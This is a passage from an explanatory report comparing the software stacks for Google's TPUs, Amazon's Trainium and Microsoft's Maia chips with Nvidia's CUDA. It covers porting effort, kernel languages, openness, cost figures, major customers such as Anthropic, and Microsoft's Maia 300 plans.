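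Most existing Pallas kernels, which account for much of the work, can move to TorchTPU with small changes. Ibarra and colleagues write that Qwen3.5, the first model for the new vLLM version, took hundreds of engineering hours. Google reports that between April and June 2026, its engineers made Qwen3.5 about 3.1 times as fast on workloads that mostly generate text and 4.7 times as fast on those that mostly read prompts. They reused kernels from earlier models and wrote new ones mainly for new parts, such as Gated DeltaNet. Liang, Goel and Singh describe gains of up to 48% for Mistral 3 Large, another mixture-of-experts model, in *Inside the optimization of Mistral 3 large inference on Ironwood*.

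This is the closest thing to a published account of both the effort and the result of porting a large model to TPUs. However, Google's own engineers did much of the work, and they had the best access to the hardware's designers.

In September, Ibarra and colleagues found that Google's Ironwood TPU was competitive with Nvidia's B200 and B300 at running Qwen3.5 with eight-bit numbers. Ironwood used a pre-release version of vLLM on TorchTPU. When each user received 100 tokens per second, a million tokens cost about $0.18 on Ironwood, $0.22 on the B200 and $0.28 on the B300. Ironwood usually processed fewer tokens per second than the Nvidia chips, but it cost less per hour. At 20 tokens per second per user, it processed about 5% more tokens per second, and delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200, but users waited longer for a reply to begin, an average of 5.4 seconds compared with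 3.8.

These costs use SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a large buyer pays for each chip, and the test excluded two of Nvidia's strengths. The first is four-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood can't do directly. Nvidia's GPUs stay ahead when they use it. The second is reading prompts on one group of chips and generating text on another. Google does this for its own Gemini models but had not yet fully optimized it in its public software. With this technique, Nvidia's 72-GPU racks had an advantage of about 30% per dollar at medium response times.

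The public tools can be harder to use than Nvidia's. When Sail Research profiled SGLang's JAX version on a TPU, it found Google's trace viewer poor enough that it converted the files and opened them in another program. New models also tend to arrive later on TPUs. HardverFokusz.hu's *A Meta a Google AI-chipjeit használja a PyTorch-hoz* (2026) reported in October that, by 2027, the developers aim to support new open models on TPUs as soon as they are released. This is already the goal for both engines on Nvidia's GPUs.

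### Who uses TPUs outside Google

Anthropic, the largest outside user of TPUs, trains and runs its Claude models partly on them. Ibarra and colleagues write that by November 2025 it had committed to more than a million of the chips, about 400,000 to buy and 600,000 to rent. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) adds up the related sums in Anthropic's October filing for its share sale. They include $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems, $114.5 billion in contracts with Google Cloud, and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion in further TPU spending from 2028 to 2031. The total is at least $400 billion, although the filing doesn't show how much of the Google Cloud spending is for TPUs.

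Meta now uses TPUs in production through the TorchTPU version of SGLang, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, published on October 22. Meta is a particularly good test of the software because it created PyTorch and already had plenty of Nvidia GPUs. But it also helped write TorchTPU, so its experience is weak evidence of how easily an ordinary customer could switch to TPUs.

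Google used to keep TPUs in its own data centers. By July 2026 it was selling them to companies for their own premises, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Oracle plans to rent out Google's eighth-generation TPUs from 2027, and would be the first large rival cloud to do so. Parekh also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead the optimization of its models for TPUs.

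On November 9, Vahdat (2026) reported in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. Nvidia counts millions of developers, but a single TPU customer like Anthropic can buy more chips than thousands of small teams, and can afford to hire kernel engineers. These large purchases show that Nvidia's software no longer keeps the biggest buyers from leaving. Whether smaller PyTorch users switch depends much more on TorchTPU.

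### How Google and Microsoft differ

Google has been designing TPUs for more than a decade and has used the XLA compiler for its largest models for much of that time, while Microsoft presented its first Maia toolkit in 2024. Google's lead is smaller for PyTorch, because TorchTPU has been public only since October and is still at version 0.2.0. But outsiders can download TorchTPU, try its operators to check Google's statements, and report bugs, whereas Microsoft has published neither its Maia backend nor a list of the operators it supports.

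JAX, Pallas and much of XLA are open source, and Google publishes manuals and a free online book about running large models on TPUs. But Google has long distributed the part that produces TPU machine code only as a compiled library, as Nvidia does with `ptxas`. For most developers, access to a chip matters more than open code. A student can rent a TPU from Google Cloud and measure a kernel's performance the same day, but Microsoft has not said when outsiders will be able to rent a Maia 200.

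Microsoft's choice of Triton gives it one potential advantage over Google. A team with Triton kernels for Nvidia's GPUs has to rewrite them in Pallas or Helion for a TPU, but could try compiling them for Maia as they are. Meta's experience with MTIA, where 11 of 16 kernels carried over directly, suggests this could save a lot of work. Google still leads in documentation and access, though, and outsiders can't benefit from Microsoft's advantage until they can run their kernels on a Maia chip.

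## How does Amazon's software for its Trainium chips compare?

Amazon's software for its Trainium chips, the Neuron SDK, does most of the same jobs as Microsoft's Maia toolkit, but anyone can download the tools and rent a chip to run them on. For writing kernels, Microsoft adopted Triton and added NPL for experts, while Amazon designed its own Python-based language, the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), which works only on Amazon's chips.

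Amazon, like Google, was late to support PyTorch natively. In October 2026, the same week that Google released TorchTPU, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), opened a PyTorch backend called TorchNeuron to everyone. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool*, presented it as a challenge to Nvidia, much as Reuters had presented Microsoft's toolkit in January.

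### From PyTorch to a Trainium program

A developer moves a PyTorch model to Trainium with `model.to('neuron')`. Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchNeuron*, labels this line "the only change" in a sample training program, though a developer compiling the model must also select the Neuron backend. PyTorch loads TorchNeuron automatically on a machine with Trainium chips, so the program doesn't need the extra import shown on Microsoft's slide for Maia 100.

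By default, operators run one at a time. As AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?* explains, the backend compiles each operator the first time a program uses it with a given input size, then saves the result for reuse. If Trainium has no version of an operator, the CPU runs it and the developer gets a warning. An optional setting merges operators that are waiting to run, much like TorchTPU's fused mode.

Compiling a whole model makes it faster, but by default the compilation stops if the compiler can't translate an operator. A model that ran in testing can therefore fail when a developer prepares it for production. Trainium also runs 64-bit floating-point calculations in 32 bits. Language models rarely need the extra precision, but some scientific programs do.

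AWS's *Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)* describes the four stages of the Neuron compiler. The compiler first uses XLA, which Google developed for TPUs, to simplify the model and merge operators. It then turns the result into loops over small blocks of data, translates those loops into Trainium instructions, and finally decides where to store each piece of data and when to run each instruction.

This path bypasses TorchInductor, the part of PyTorch that generates Triton kernels for GPUs, so Amazon's own compiler has to do that work.

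Neuron also supports JAX. Google describes a plug-in that connects JAX to Trainium through XLA. AWS still updates the plug-in but lists JAX under "other frameworks" in the Neuron documentation. For serving language models, AWS offers plug-ins for vLLM and, since November, SGLang. AWS says its profiler, Neuron Explorer, links each event on the chip to the line of PyTorch, JAX or NKI code that caused it.

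### What an NKI kernel looks like

A Trainium chip has a few large cores, each with four engines. The Tensor Engine multiplies matrices, the Vector Engine combines several inputs, and the Scalar Engine applies a function to each number. GpSimd consists of small general-purpose processors for everything else. As on Maia, software manages the on-chip memory, which includes a 24 MB scratchpad called SBUF and a separate memory called PSUM that adds up partial results (Tang et al.).

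This NKI kernel adds two lists of numbers, like the earlier examples in Triton and Pallas:

```python
@nki.jit
def add(a, b, c):
    for i in range(a.shape[1] // 512):
        s = i * 512
        x = nl.load(a[0:128, s:s+512])
        y = nl.load(b[0:128, s:s+512])
        nl.store(c[0:128, s:s+512], nl.add(x, y))
```

The programmer arranges each list as a table with 128 rows, the most that one tile can have. If the lists have 1,048,576 numbers each, the tables have 8,192 columns and the loop runs 16 times. Each round copies a 128-by-512 piece of each table into the scratchpad, adds the two pieces, and copies the sums back to main memory. The code specifies a rectangular piece of each table, so the compiler doesn't have to work out the shape from a list of addresses, as a Triton compiler often must.

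Matrix multiplication shows how much NKI leaves to the programmer. *Axon* (2026), a paper on optimizing such programs automatically, explains a kernel adapted from Amazon's tutorial. One instruction multiplies a 128-by-128 piece of matrix *a* by a 128-by-512 piece of matrix *b*, and PSUM adds the product to a running total. If both matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, the result has 256 tiles, and each takes 32 of these instructions, or 8,192 in all.

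The tutorial kernel is simple but wasteful, because it loads both pieces from main memory before every instruction. With 16-bit numbers, it reads about 1.34 GB, 20 times the combined size of the two matrices. A better kernel could keep a 4.2 MB strip of *b*, 512 columns wide, in the scratchpad and use it with every row of *a* before loading the next strip. It would then read *b* once and *a* eight times, about 0.3 GB in total.

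The Neuron compiler chooses tile sizes and loop orders for ordinary PyTorch code. NKI kernels skip the compiler's first three stages, so the programmer makes these choices instead. A carelessly written kernel can be slower than the code it replaces.

### NKI, NPL and Triton

NKI offers two levels of control. AWS's *About Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)* compares the higher level, `nki.language`, with Triton and the Python library NumPy. The lower level, `nki.isa`, gives direct access to the chip's instructions. A programmer can use both in the same kernel, for example by loading data with a simple command and then choosing the exact instruction that processes it. For some operations, the programmer can also choose which of the chip's engines runs them.

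In all three languages, the programmer divides the data into blocks. Triton's compiler then makes most of the remaining decisions, including where each block sits in on-chip memory. In NKI and NPL, the programmer can make those decisions.

NKI does more than NPL to synchronize the chip's engines. On Maia, the programmer sets up semaphores so that a tensor unit waits for its data. In NKI, the programmer writes a sequence of steps, and the compiler lets steps overlap if they don't depend on each other. AWS says the compiler otherwise keeps the order and memory placement that the programmer chose. NKI programmers should therefore get fewer of the timing errors that can make a Maia kernel hang or use old data, but they have somewhat less control.

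NKI kernels run only on Amazon's chips and NPL kernels only on Microsoft's, whereas the same Triton source can in principle run on a GPU or on Maia. NKI code isn't fully portable even among Trainium chips. AWS's *NKI FAQ* lists only Trainium2 and Trainium3 as supported, and some features, such as arithmetic in the newer eight-bit formats, require Trainium3.

Outsiders can learn NKI much more easily than NPL. Unlike Microsoft, AWS publishes manuals, tutorials and a library of finished kernels. In April, AWS (2026) released a simulator that runs NKI kernels on an ordinary CPU, so a student can write and debug kernels before paying for a chip.

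### What changed in a year

In December 2025, AWS (2025) offered TorchNeuron and a new NKI compiler only to selected testers. NKI left beta in April. AWS moved TorchNeuron to public beta in October with Neuron 2.33.0, and by late November it listed 2.33.1 as the latest version.

The kernel library grew quickly over the same period. AWS (2026) added 22 kernels in May, and the next three releases added another 52, most of them experimental. The October batch included kernels for DeepSeek-V3.2 and for Gated DeltaNet, the attention replacement in Qwen3.5. But the library's index has no entry for DeepSeek-V4, which came out in April and ran on AMD's and Huawei's chips within about a day. Trainium may be able to run V4 without special kernels, but probably not at a competitive speed.

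The October release also served OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b up to 2.5 times as fast as the August one, according to AWS's release notes (2026). Like AMD's large gains on DeepSeek-V4, a gain this large suggests that the earlier version left much of the chip's capacity unused. AWS gives no comparison with Nvidia for this test.

The rapid changes create extra maintenance work for customers. NKI went through five numbered versions between April and October. In August, AWS told programmers to stop using one of NKI's loop commands and provided replacements. In October, it changed the default eight-bit format in two matrix multiplication kernels, which alters their results without an error message. A team that upgraded without reading the release notes could have spent days looking for the cause.

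In Neuron 2.34, the next numbered release, AWS also plans to drop two larger components, its older inference library and the inference path based on PyTorch/XLA. Customers who built on them will have to move to TorchNeuron or the vLLM plug-in, which are both still new. Nvidia's PTX lets most CUDA users avoid this kind of move.

### How open Neuron is

At its re:Invent conference in December 2025, AWS announced that it would open-source the whole Neuron stack, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of one of the talks. Its releases since then include TorchNeuron, the kernel library, the vLLM plug-in, sample code, and sets of instructions that help AI agents write and tune NKI kernels, according to AWS's *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution*. One set guides an agent through moving a whole model from Hugging Face to Trainium.

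It is less clear whether the compilers are open source. AWS's introduction to NKI says the NKI compiler's code is on GitHub, but the list of repositories includes neither that compiler nor the graph compiler, which handles the rest of a PyTorch model. Even with the NKI compiler's source, an outsider couldn't follow a kernel all the way to machine code, because the graph compiler's last stage produces that code. Google and Nvidia also keep the equivalent parts of their software closed.

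A developer who finds an operator missing from TorchNeuron can look it up in a public compatibility table, read the backend's code and propose a fix. Developers cannot do any of this with Maia because Microsoft has not published its backend.

### Anthropic's kernels

Anthropic is by far the most important outside user of Trainium. Soon after Anthropic was founded in 2021, Amazon's chip designers lent its researchers a first-generation Trainium chip for a weekend. That weekend, one of the researchers found a compiler flaw that was slowing the chip down, Amazon's Gadi Hutt told Semafor.

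Anthropic now writes much of its Trainium software itself. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic uses its own inference engine and writes all its kernels in NKI. In an AWS presentation on Trainium3, Anthropic's Jonathan Gray said the company kept the Tensor Engine 60% busy on Trainium2 and more than 90% busy on Trainium3. Some of that gain may come from the newer chip, which has faster instructions for softmax, rather than from better kernels.

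According to Gray's presentation, nearly a million Trainium2 chips were serving most of Claude's traffic. daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab* gives a higher figure of more than a million chips running Claude, out of 1.4 million Trainium chips of all generations. Claude would then account for over 70% of the Trainium chips Amazon had deployed.

Anthropic's success is good evidence for the chip and NKI, but it provides little evidence about TorchNeuron or the automatic compiler, which matter more to customers without a team of kernel engineers. A company that pays for a million chips can also expect Amazon's engineers to fix its problems first.

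OpenAI may become a second user on this scale. daily.dev also mentions a deal to supply it with 2 gigawatts of Trainium computing.

### What smaller users report

Most accounts from smaller customers come from Amazon's own events and web pages. Splash Music, a company whose model turns humming into songs, told the re:Invent audience that Trainium had cut its training costs by 54% and raised throughput by 8.3%, so most of the saving must have come from cheaper computing rather than speed. AWS also quotes the AI company Poolside, which praised Trainium's price but said that native PyTorch and vLLM support, not yet available at the time, would give it more flexibility. Radar Digital's *Amazon TorchNeuron enables running PyTorch on Trainium chips* (2026) reported that more than 30 early customers had used TorchNeuron by its public release.

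Researchers have been more critical. *Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp* notes that the compiler optimizes PyTorch models automatically but keeps users from making low-level improvements. The project, which uses AI to tune kernels, therefore worked in NKI instead. Amazon released NKI only in 2024, two years after the first Trainium chips went into service.

The clearest example of Amazon's software limiting use of the hardware is the GpSimd processors. AWS describes them as suitable for custom operations, but *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* found no official way to add such an operation to a kernel on Trainium2 or Trainium3. NKI offers only a few built-in commands for these processors. Amazon has a separate tool for programming them in C++, but it works only with first-generation Trainium and the related Inferentia2 chip, and operators written with it can't run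 inside an NKI kernel.

The researchers worked out for themselves how Amazon's software loads code onto these processors, then built a tool that inserts their own code into a finished NKI program. An update could break this method, so few companies would run a commercial service on it. In October, AWS stopped developing the C++ tool and told its users to switch to NKI, which still doesn't cover the chip's full instruction set.

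When Trainium3 came out in December 2025, an anonymous commenter in the discussion *Amazon launches Trainium3* assumed that Anthropic got plenty of help from Amazon and wondered why cloud companies didn't invest far more in their development tools. The comment is weak evidence, and it predates the public release of TorchNeuron.

New hardware will soon add to Amazon's software work. On December 1, 2026, Amazon introduced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip with very fast on-chip memory. Trainium3 processes the prompt and the second chip generates the reply. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Ergo, a new Amazon model, produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair. The system is in limited preview, and it is unclear whether developers outside Amazon will be able to write kernels for the second chip.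 Trainium4 is due in 2027.

### The four stacks side by side

| | CUDA | Maia SDK | Google's stack | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main framework | PyTorch | PyTorch | JAX; PyTorch through TorchTPU since October 2026 | PyTorch; JAX also works |
| Kernel language | CUDA C++, CUDA Tile | Triton, NPL | Pallas | NKI |
| Triton support | Yes | Yes, through Microsoft's own compiler | No, but Helion can produce Pallas code | None announced |
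| What is open source | Some libraries, but not the main compiler, driver or math libraries | Triton itself, but apparently not Microsoft's backend | JAX, Pallas, TorchTPU and much of XLA, but not the part that produces machine code | TorchNeuron, kernel library and vLLM plug-in; NKI compiler according to AWS; apparently not the graph compiler |
| Who can use the chip today | Anyone who buys or rents one | Microsoft; Azure customers indirectly, through its services | Anyone who rents one from Google Cloud; some companies can buy them | Anyone who rents one from AWS |
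| Largest known outside user | The big cloud companies are among the largest | None known to rent the chip directly | Anthropic | Anthropic |

By choosing Triton, Microsoft gained access to existing code and skills. A team can try its Triton kernels for GPUs on Maia before deciding whether to rewrite them, but on Trainium it has to rewrite them in NKI or find replacements in Amazon's library. Microsoft can also use the Triton kernels that PyTorch generates. AI agents have an easier start with Triton too, because public code contains many examples of it. For NKI, Tang and colleagues drew on only about 30 public kernels when they built a training set.

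By using Triton, Microsoft gave up control over the language. When Trainium3 gained a new instruction for its Scalar Engine, Amazon added a matching command to NKI. To do the same in Triton, Microsoft would have to persuade the project's other developers to accept a feature for Maia, or maintain its own version, as Meta does for MTIA. Kernels that used the additions would no longer run on other chips.

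Shared source code can also hide differences between chips. The Triton kernel that adds two lists of a million numbers starts 977 program instances, which a GPU spreads over its processors automatically. *Development Differences Between Ascend and GPUs* says the number of instances on Huawei's Ascend chips should not exceed the number of cores, so a programmer would have to start fewer instances and have each one loop over several blocks. Maia's compiler may handle this better, but without a public manual, developers can't tell which GPU programming habits will cause problems on Maia.

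Although Microsoft chose Triton, it still has to maintain its own language, NPL, for the most demanding kernels. A programmer using Amazon's NKI can tune one slow step with low-level instructions without changing the rest of the kernel. Microsoft has not said whether a Triton kernel can include NPL code. If it can't, a team with one slow step may have to rewrite the whole kernel in NPL.

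## Who uses Maia and its toolkit so far, and what has that meant for Nvidia?

Microsoft accounts for almost all known use of Maia. It runs models on the chip for Copilot and other services, whose customers don't work with the chip or its software directly. Microsoft has not named any outside developer who programs Maia directly, and it still gets large numbers of GPUs from Nvidia.

### Models behind Microsoft's services

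In January, Guthrie said Maia 200 would run OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.2. He also said it would lower the cost of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, and of Foundry, which businesses use to build applications on AI models. McCallion (2026) summarized Guthrie's October update in *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative*. Slashdot's *Microsoft Reveals Maia 300 AI Chip* (2026) adds that open-source models run on the chip. The table compares the January plans with the October update.

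| Model or service | Plan in January 2026 | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | GPT-5.2 and others | In production |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Planned | In production |
| Microsoft's own models (MAI) | Synthetic data and reinforcement learning | In production |
| Open-source models | Not mentioned | Running |
| Foundry | Planned | Due by the end of 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | Not mentioned | Due by the end of 2026 |

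It is unclear how much of Copilot runs on Maia. *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster* (Chiappetta, 2026) describes the Copilot workloads as "limited", which could mean a few features or a small share of all requests. Moore wrote in January that Foundry was already using Maia, but in October Microsoft still listed Foundry as a future user.

Foundry's customers are mostly developers, but they won't have to learn the Maia toolkit. Their programs send text to a model over the internet and get text back, so they won't have to change any code if Microsoft moves the model from a GPU to Maia. Peddie similarly says that Microsoft can change the hardware behind its services without changing the model a customer sees.

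Microsoft's model team also planned to use Maia 200 for part of its training work. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, and a single round with 64 answers of 2,000 tokens to each of 10,000 problems would take 1.28 billion tokens. Maia could generate those while other chips adjust the model's weights. The October coverage confirms that MAI models run on Maia, but not that the team uses it this way.

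Microsoft first deployed Maia 200 in one data center region near Des Moines, with Phoenix next. By October, it was deploying the chip in the United States, Europe and Australia, according to Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026). Microsoft does not appear to have published the number of chips at any site.

This is better evidence that Microsoft's software works than the one small model in Xu and colleagues' August paper. Someone has ported models from at least three sources to Maia and made them reliable enough for paying customers. But Microsoft hasn't said how long the ports took, how much of the code is in Triton and how much in NPL, or whether OpenAI's engineers did any of the work, so an outside team can't tell from these ports how hard its own would be.

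### Outside developers

Microsoft has not published a list of participants in the toolkit preview, and Peddie notes that the company named no outside customers for the chip in its October announcement. No one outside Microsoft appears to have released a kernel library, a research paper or a ported model made with the toolkit.

Some people may be using the preview privately, since companies often can't discuss software they are testing. But outsiders have little reason to do much with it while they can't rent a chip to run their kernels on. Obscurity alone doesn't explain the lack of public work on Maia, since researchers have published tuned kernels for much more obscure chips, such as FuriosaAI's RNGD.

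### Maia 300 and the plan for 2027

Microsoft announced Maia 300 on October 12 at a data center hardware conference in San Jose. Chief executive Satya Nadella called the plan the company's "biggest bet yet on our own silicon." Production deployments start in 2027, and Microsoft intends to install enough Maia chips to draw several gigawatts of power. *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes that as roughly the output of several large nuclear reactors.

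Maia is to become the "primary AI inference system" for Microsoft's products and services. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft makes ‘biggest bet yet’ on its own silicon*, takes this to mean that Maia will handle most of the AI work behind them. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* that this will happen "over time." Peddie points out that Microsoft hasn't given Maia's planned share of requests, computing power or spending, so outsiders have no figure to hold the company to.

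A rack of 96 Maia 300 chips draws up to 167 kilowatts, or about 1.74 kilowatts per chip, so a gigawatt could run about 575,000 chips before allowing for cooling and other losses. Kitson (2026) reports in *Microsoft Maia 300 chip to reduce dependence on Nvidia* that Microsoft plans to install more than a million by next year. A million would draw about 1.7 gigawatts, which is plausible for the early part of such a plan, but the rest of the October coverage doesn't mention the million-chip figure.

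Microsoft says a full Maia 300 rack will produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. Peddie attributes much of the increase to memory. The new rack holds twice as many chips, each with 2.5 times the bandwidth, so it can read data five times as fast. Other changes would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.4. Narrower number formats could provide some of that, because Maia 300 can store weights in fewer than three bits. At three bits, a model with 70 billion weights would take up 26 GB instead of 35 GB at four bits, and the chip could read it in three quarters of the time. Engineers would then have to check whether the narrower format had made the model's answers worse.

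Microsoft claims a smaller gain in efficiency, more than 2.5 times the performance per watt of Maia 200, so the sevenfold increase in output could require up to 2.8 times as much power per rack.

### Will Maia 200 code run on Maia 300?

Microsoft does not appear to have promised that kernels for Maia 200 will run unchanged on its successor. The new chip keeps the programming approach that Xu and colleagues describe for Maia 200, so engineers can reuse their methods and probably much of their code. They may have to recompile or rewrite individual kernels.

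Peddie says a scheduler can move work from one Maia 300 rack to spare chips in another without changes to the kernels. But a team with Maia 200 code needs to know whether it can move that code between generations.

Changes to the network could also affect code that runs on several chips. Direct links connect all four chips on a Maia 200 tray, but only pairs of chips on Maia 300, which uses switches to connect all 96 chips in the rack. A program that sends data directly to its three neighbors would need to route that data differently. MCCL, Microsoft's communication library, could hide this change from developers who use its standard collectives.

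The larger group of connected chips would help with mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts would have to span several Maia 200 trays, but the model would take up only 3% of a Maia 300 rack's 27.6 TB of memory. Engineers would have to place the experts differently to benefit.

Microsoft also plans to use separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing replies. One group reads the prompt, then sends the KV cache over the network to the other. A service for long documents can assign more chips to reading, and a chat service can assign more to writing. The serving software has to manage these groups and transfers, even if the kernels stay the same.

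### The doubts about tokens per megawatt

Microsoft's main claim for Maia 300 is that it will produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems." The company didn't name the systems, though Deutscher thinks it probably meant Nvidia's. InfoQ reported that practitioners questioned the measure.

Without the response speed, a reader can't tell whether a 40% lead would apply to the service they want to run, because a chip can produce far more tokens per watt if each user accepts a slower reply. Suppose a Maia 300 stores a model in 35 GB and needs another 1 GB of cache for each user. To write one token for one user, it reads 36 GB, which takes 2 milliseconds at full bandwidth, so it produces 500 tokens per second. With 100 users, it reads 135 GB in 7.5 milliseconds and writes 100 tokens, or about 13,300 per second. Each user gets only 133 tokens per second, but the chip's total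 output is nearly 27 times as high, and its power use may not rise much.

Comparisons with Nvidia also depend on how recent its software is. Software improvements raised the B200's output per megawatt on DeepSeek-V4-Pro by about two thirds in six weeks. Maia 300 won't enter production until 2027, and by then Nvidia will probably have improved its software again.

Microsoft's own figures are also hard to reconcile. Chiappetta reports Microsoft's claim that Maia 200 produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as leading GPUs in parts of Teams, Copilot and Cowork. If Maia 300 is at least 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200, it should be about 4.3 times as efficient as those GPUs, but Microsoft claims only 1.4 times. The two comparisons must use different GPUs, different workloads or both. Perhaps Microsoft compared Maia 300 with newer GPUs, which would make the 1.4 figure more impressive than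 it looks, or perhaps the 1.7 figure comes from tasks that suit Maia 200 unusually well.

Comparing hardware specifications doesn't settle the matter. Kitson puts a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 GPUs at 142 kilowatts, which works out to about 13% more power per chip than Maia 300. But a chip that uses more power can also produce more tokens. In 2027, Maia 300 is more likely to compete with Rubin, Nvidia's newer GPU, which has the same amount of memory and, by Deutscher's comparison, somewhat more bandwidth.

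### Nvidia's position

Maia has not stopped Microsoft from buying Nvidia's hardware. Converge Digest reported in March that Microsoft had started up its first Vera Rubin rack, and in April that the data center company Nscale had expanded a deal with Microsoft to include more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs in Norway. A count of Microsoft's direct purchases from Nvidia would miss the GPUs in Norway, because Microsoft gets access to them through Nscale.

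Kitson puts Microsoft's expected capital spending for 2026 at more than €157 billion. With a budget that large and demand rising, Maia could take over a growing share of the work while Nvidia's sales to Microsoft also grew. If Microsoft's inference doubled from 100 units to 200 and Maia's share went from zero to 40%, GPUs would handle 120 units, 20 more than before. Nvidia would still have lost sales it might otherwise have made.

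Nvidia reported in February that its revenue had grown by 65%, to about $216 billion, in the fiscal year that ended on January 25, 2026. Microsoft announced Maia 200 the next day, so these results are a baseline. Total revenue is a poor measure of Maia's effect, because other customers may buy the GPUs that Microsoft doesn't. The share of Microsoft's inference that runs on Maia would be a better measure, but Microsoft has not disclosed it.

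Nvidia's best-known public reply to custom chips came in November 2025, after reports that Meta might use Google's TPUs. In a post on X, Nvidia congratulated Google and noted that it still supplied Google with chips. It called itself "a generation ahead of the industry" and argued that its GPUs are more versatile than chips designed for particular frameworks or functions. The argument applies to Maia too, since Microsoft designed it for inference. But versatility matters less to a company that knows which models it will run on thousands of chips for the next year.

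### Does the toolkit open a way out of CUDA?

Nellis came closest to this view in the January Reuters article, and Guthrie's promise of easy porting points the same way.

The case for this view depends more on Triton than on Maia. Every new chip with a good Triton compiler gives programmers another reason to write portable kernels instead of CUDA. A team that never uses Maia might still benefit, because the kernel it wrote with several chips in mind also runs on AMD's GPUs. Meta's experience with MTIA shows that portable kernels can work even on a chip without GPU threads, and AI agents make it easier to fix the kernels that don't carry over.

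So far, there is no public example of a developer using Microsoft's toolkit to leave CUDA. Programmers can adopt Triton and stay on Nvidia's GPUs. If Triton weakens CUDA's hold in the next year, AMD is better placed to benefit than Microsoft, because customers can already run Triton kernels on AMD's chips.

This view would look much stronger if Microsoft rented out Maia and an outside team moved a large model to it at a competitive cost. A failed attempt would also be informative if the team published the errors it hit and the operators it found missing.

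### Can cloud companies leave without outside developers?

Wall, who runs the Maia program, expects Azure to choose the hardware for most customers. If it does, Microsoft can reduce its dependence on CUDA without persuading anyone outside the company to learn NPL.

McCallion sees the Maia plan as Microsoft "extricating itself from Nvidia's ecosystem," at least for some of its AI systems. The consultant Tiago Costa argues in *Microsoft's AI Power Play* (2026) that Microsoft wants to control the cost and design of its AI systems without depending on any one supplier, while keeping Nvidia as a partner. Neither argument depends on the toolkit becoming popular.

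The economics support this view. Using the earlier invented figures of $50 million to tune a model's kernels and $5,000 saved per chip, a company with a million chips would save $5 billion, a hundred times the cost of the tuning. A company that size could tune several models a year by hand and still save money. Anthropic's large commitments to TPUs and Trainium show that a big AI developer can also do this tuning on chips it didn't design.

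Microsoft already uses Maia 200 to serve models from OpenAI and its own team, but most of the evidence for a large shift to Maia still consists of plans. Foundry was among the intended users in January but had not started using the chip by October. Microsoft also has to redo some of the porting work whenever a new model uses a different attention method or number format, and a delay could force it to serve that model on GPUs first.

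Azure also rents GPUs to customers who bring their own code. Microsoft can choose the chip for Copilot, but it can't move a customer's CUDA program to Maia without the customer's help. Even if Maia handled every Copilot request, Microsoft would still have to buy Nvidia's GPUs for this rental business.

### Does CUDA's breadth protect Nvidia anyway?

Nvidia is the main advocate of this view. It stressed in a post on X that its platform runs every AI model, and in its shareholder letter it calls customers' confidence in the platform a moat. Peddie supports the argument in an article on CUDA's twentieth year, citing the size of CUDA's library collection and its pool of programmers.

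Maia's toolkit covers very little of this. A drug company that simulates molecules, for example, may use several of Nvidia's libraries in one program, and a fast language-model chip can't replace them. Researchers who invent a new kind of attention usually write and test it on Nvidia's GPUs, so a cloud company that has left CUDA for its own services still has to port their work. Nvidia is also strong in training, where The Straits Times describes it as having a "near-lock" on chips, in contrast to the competition over inference. Microsoft's continued demand for Rubin GPUs fits this view, though it doesn't show how much CUDA influences the decision. Microsoft may just need more chips than it can get from any one source.

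The view is weakest for the largest buyers, because a company that serves a few language models needs only a small part of what CUDA offers. Nvidia could therefore lose a substantial share of the inference market while keeping nearly all of its CUDA developers, and its counts of those developers would not reflect the loss.
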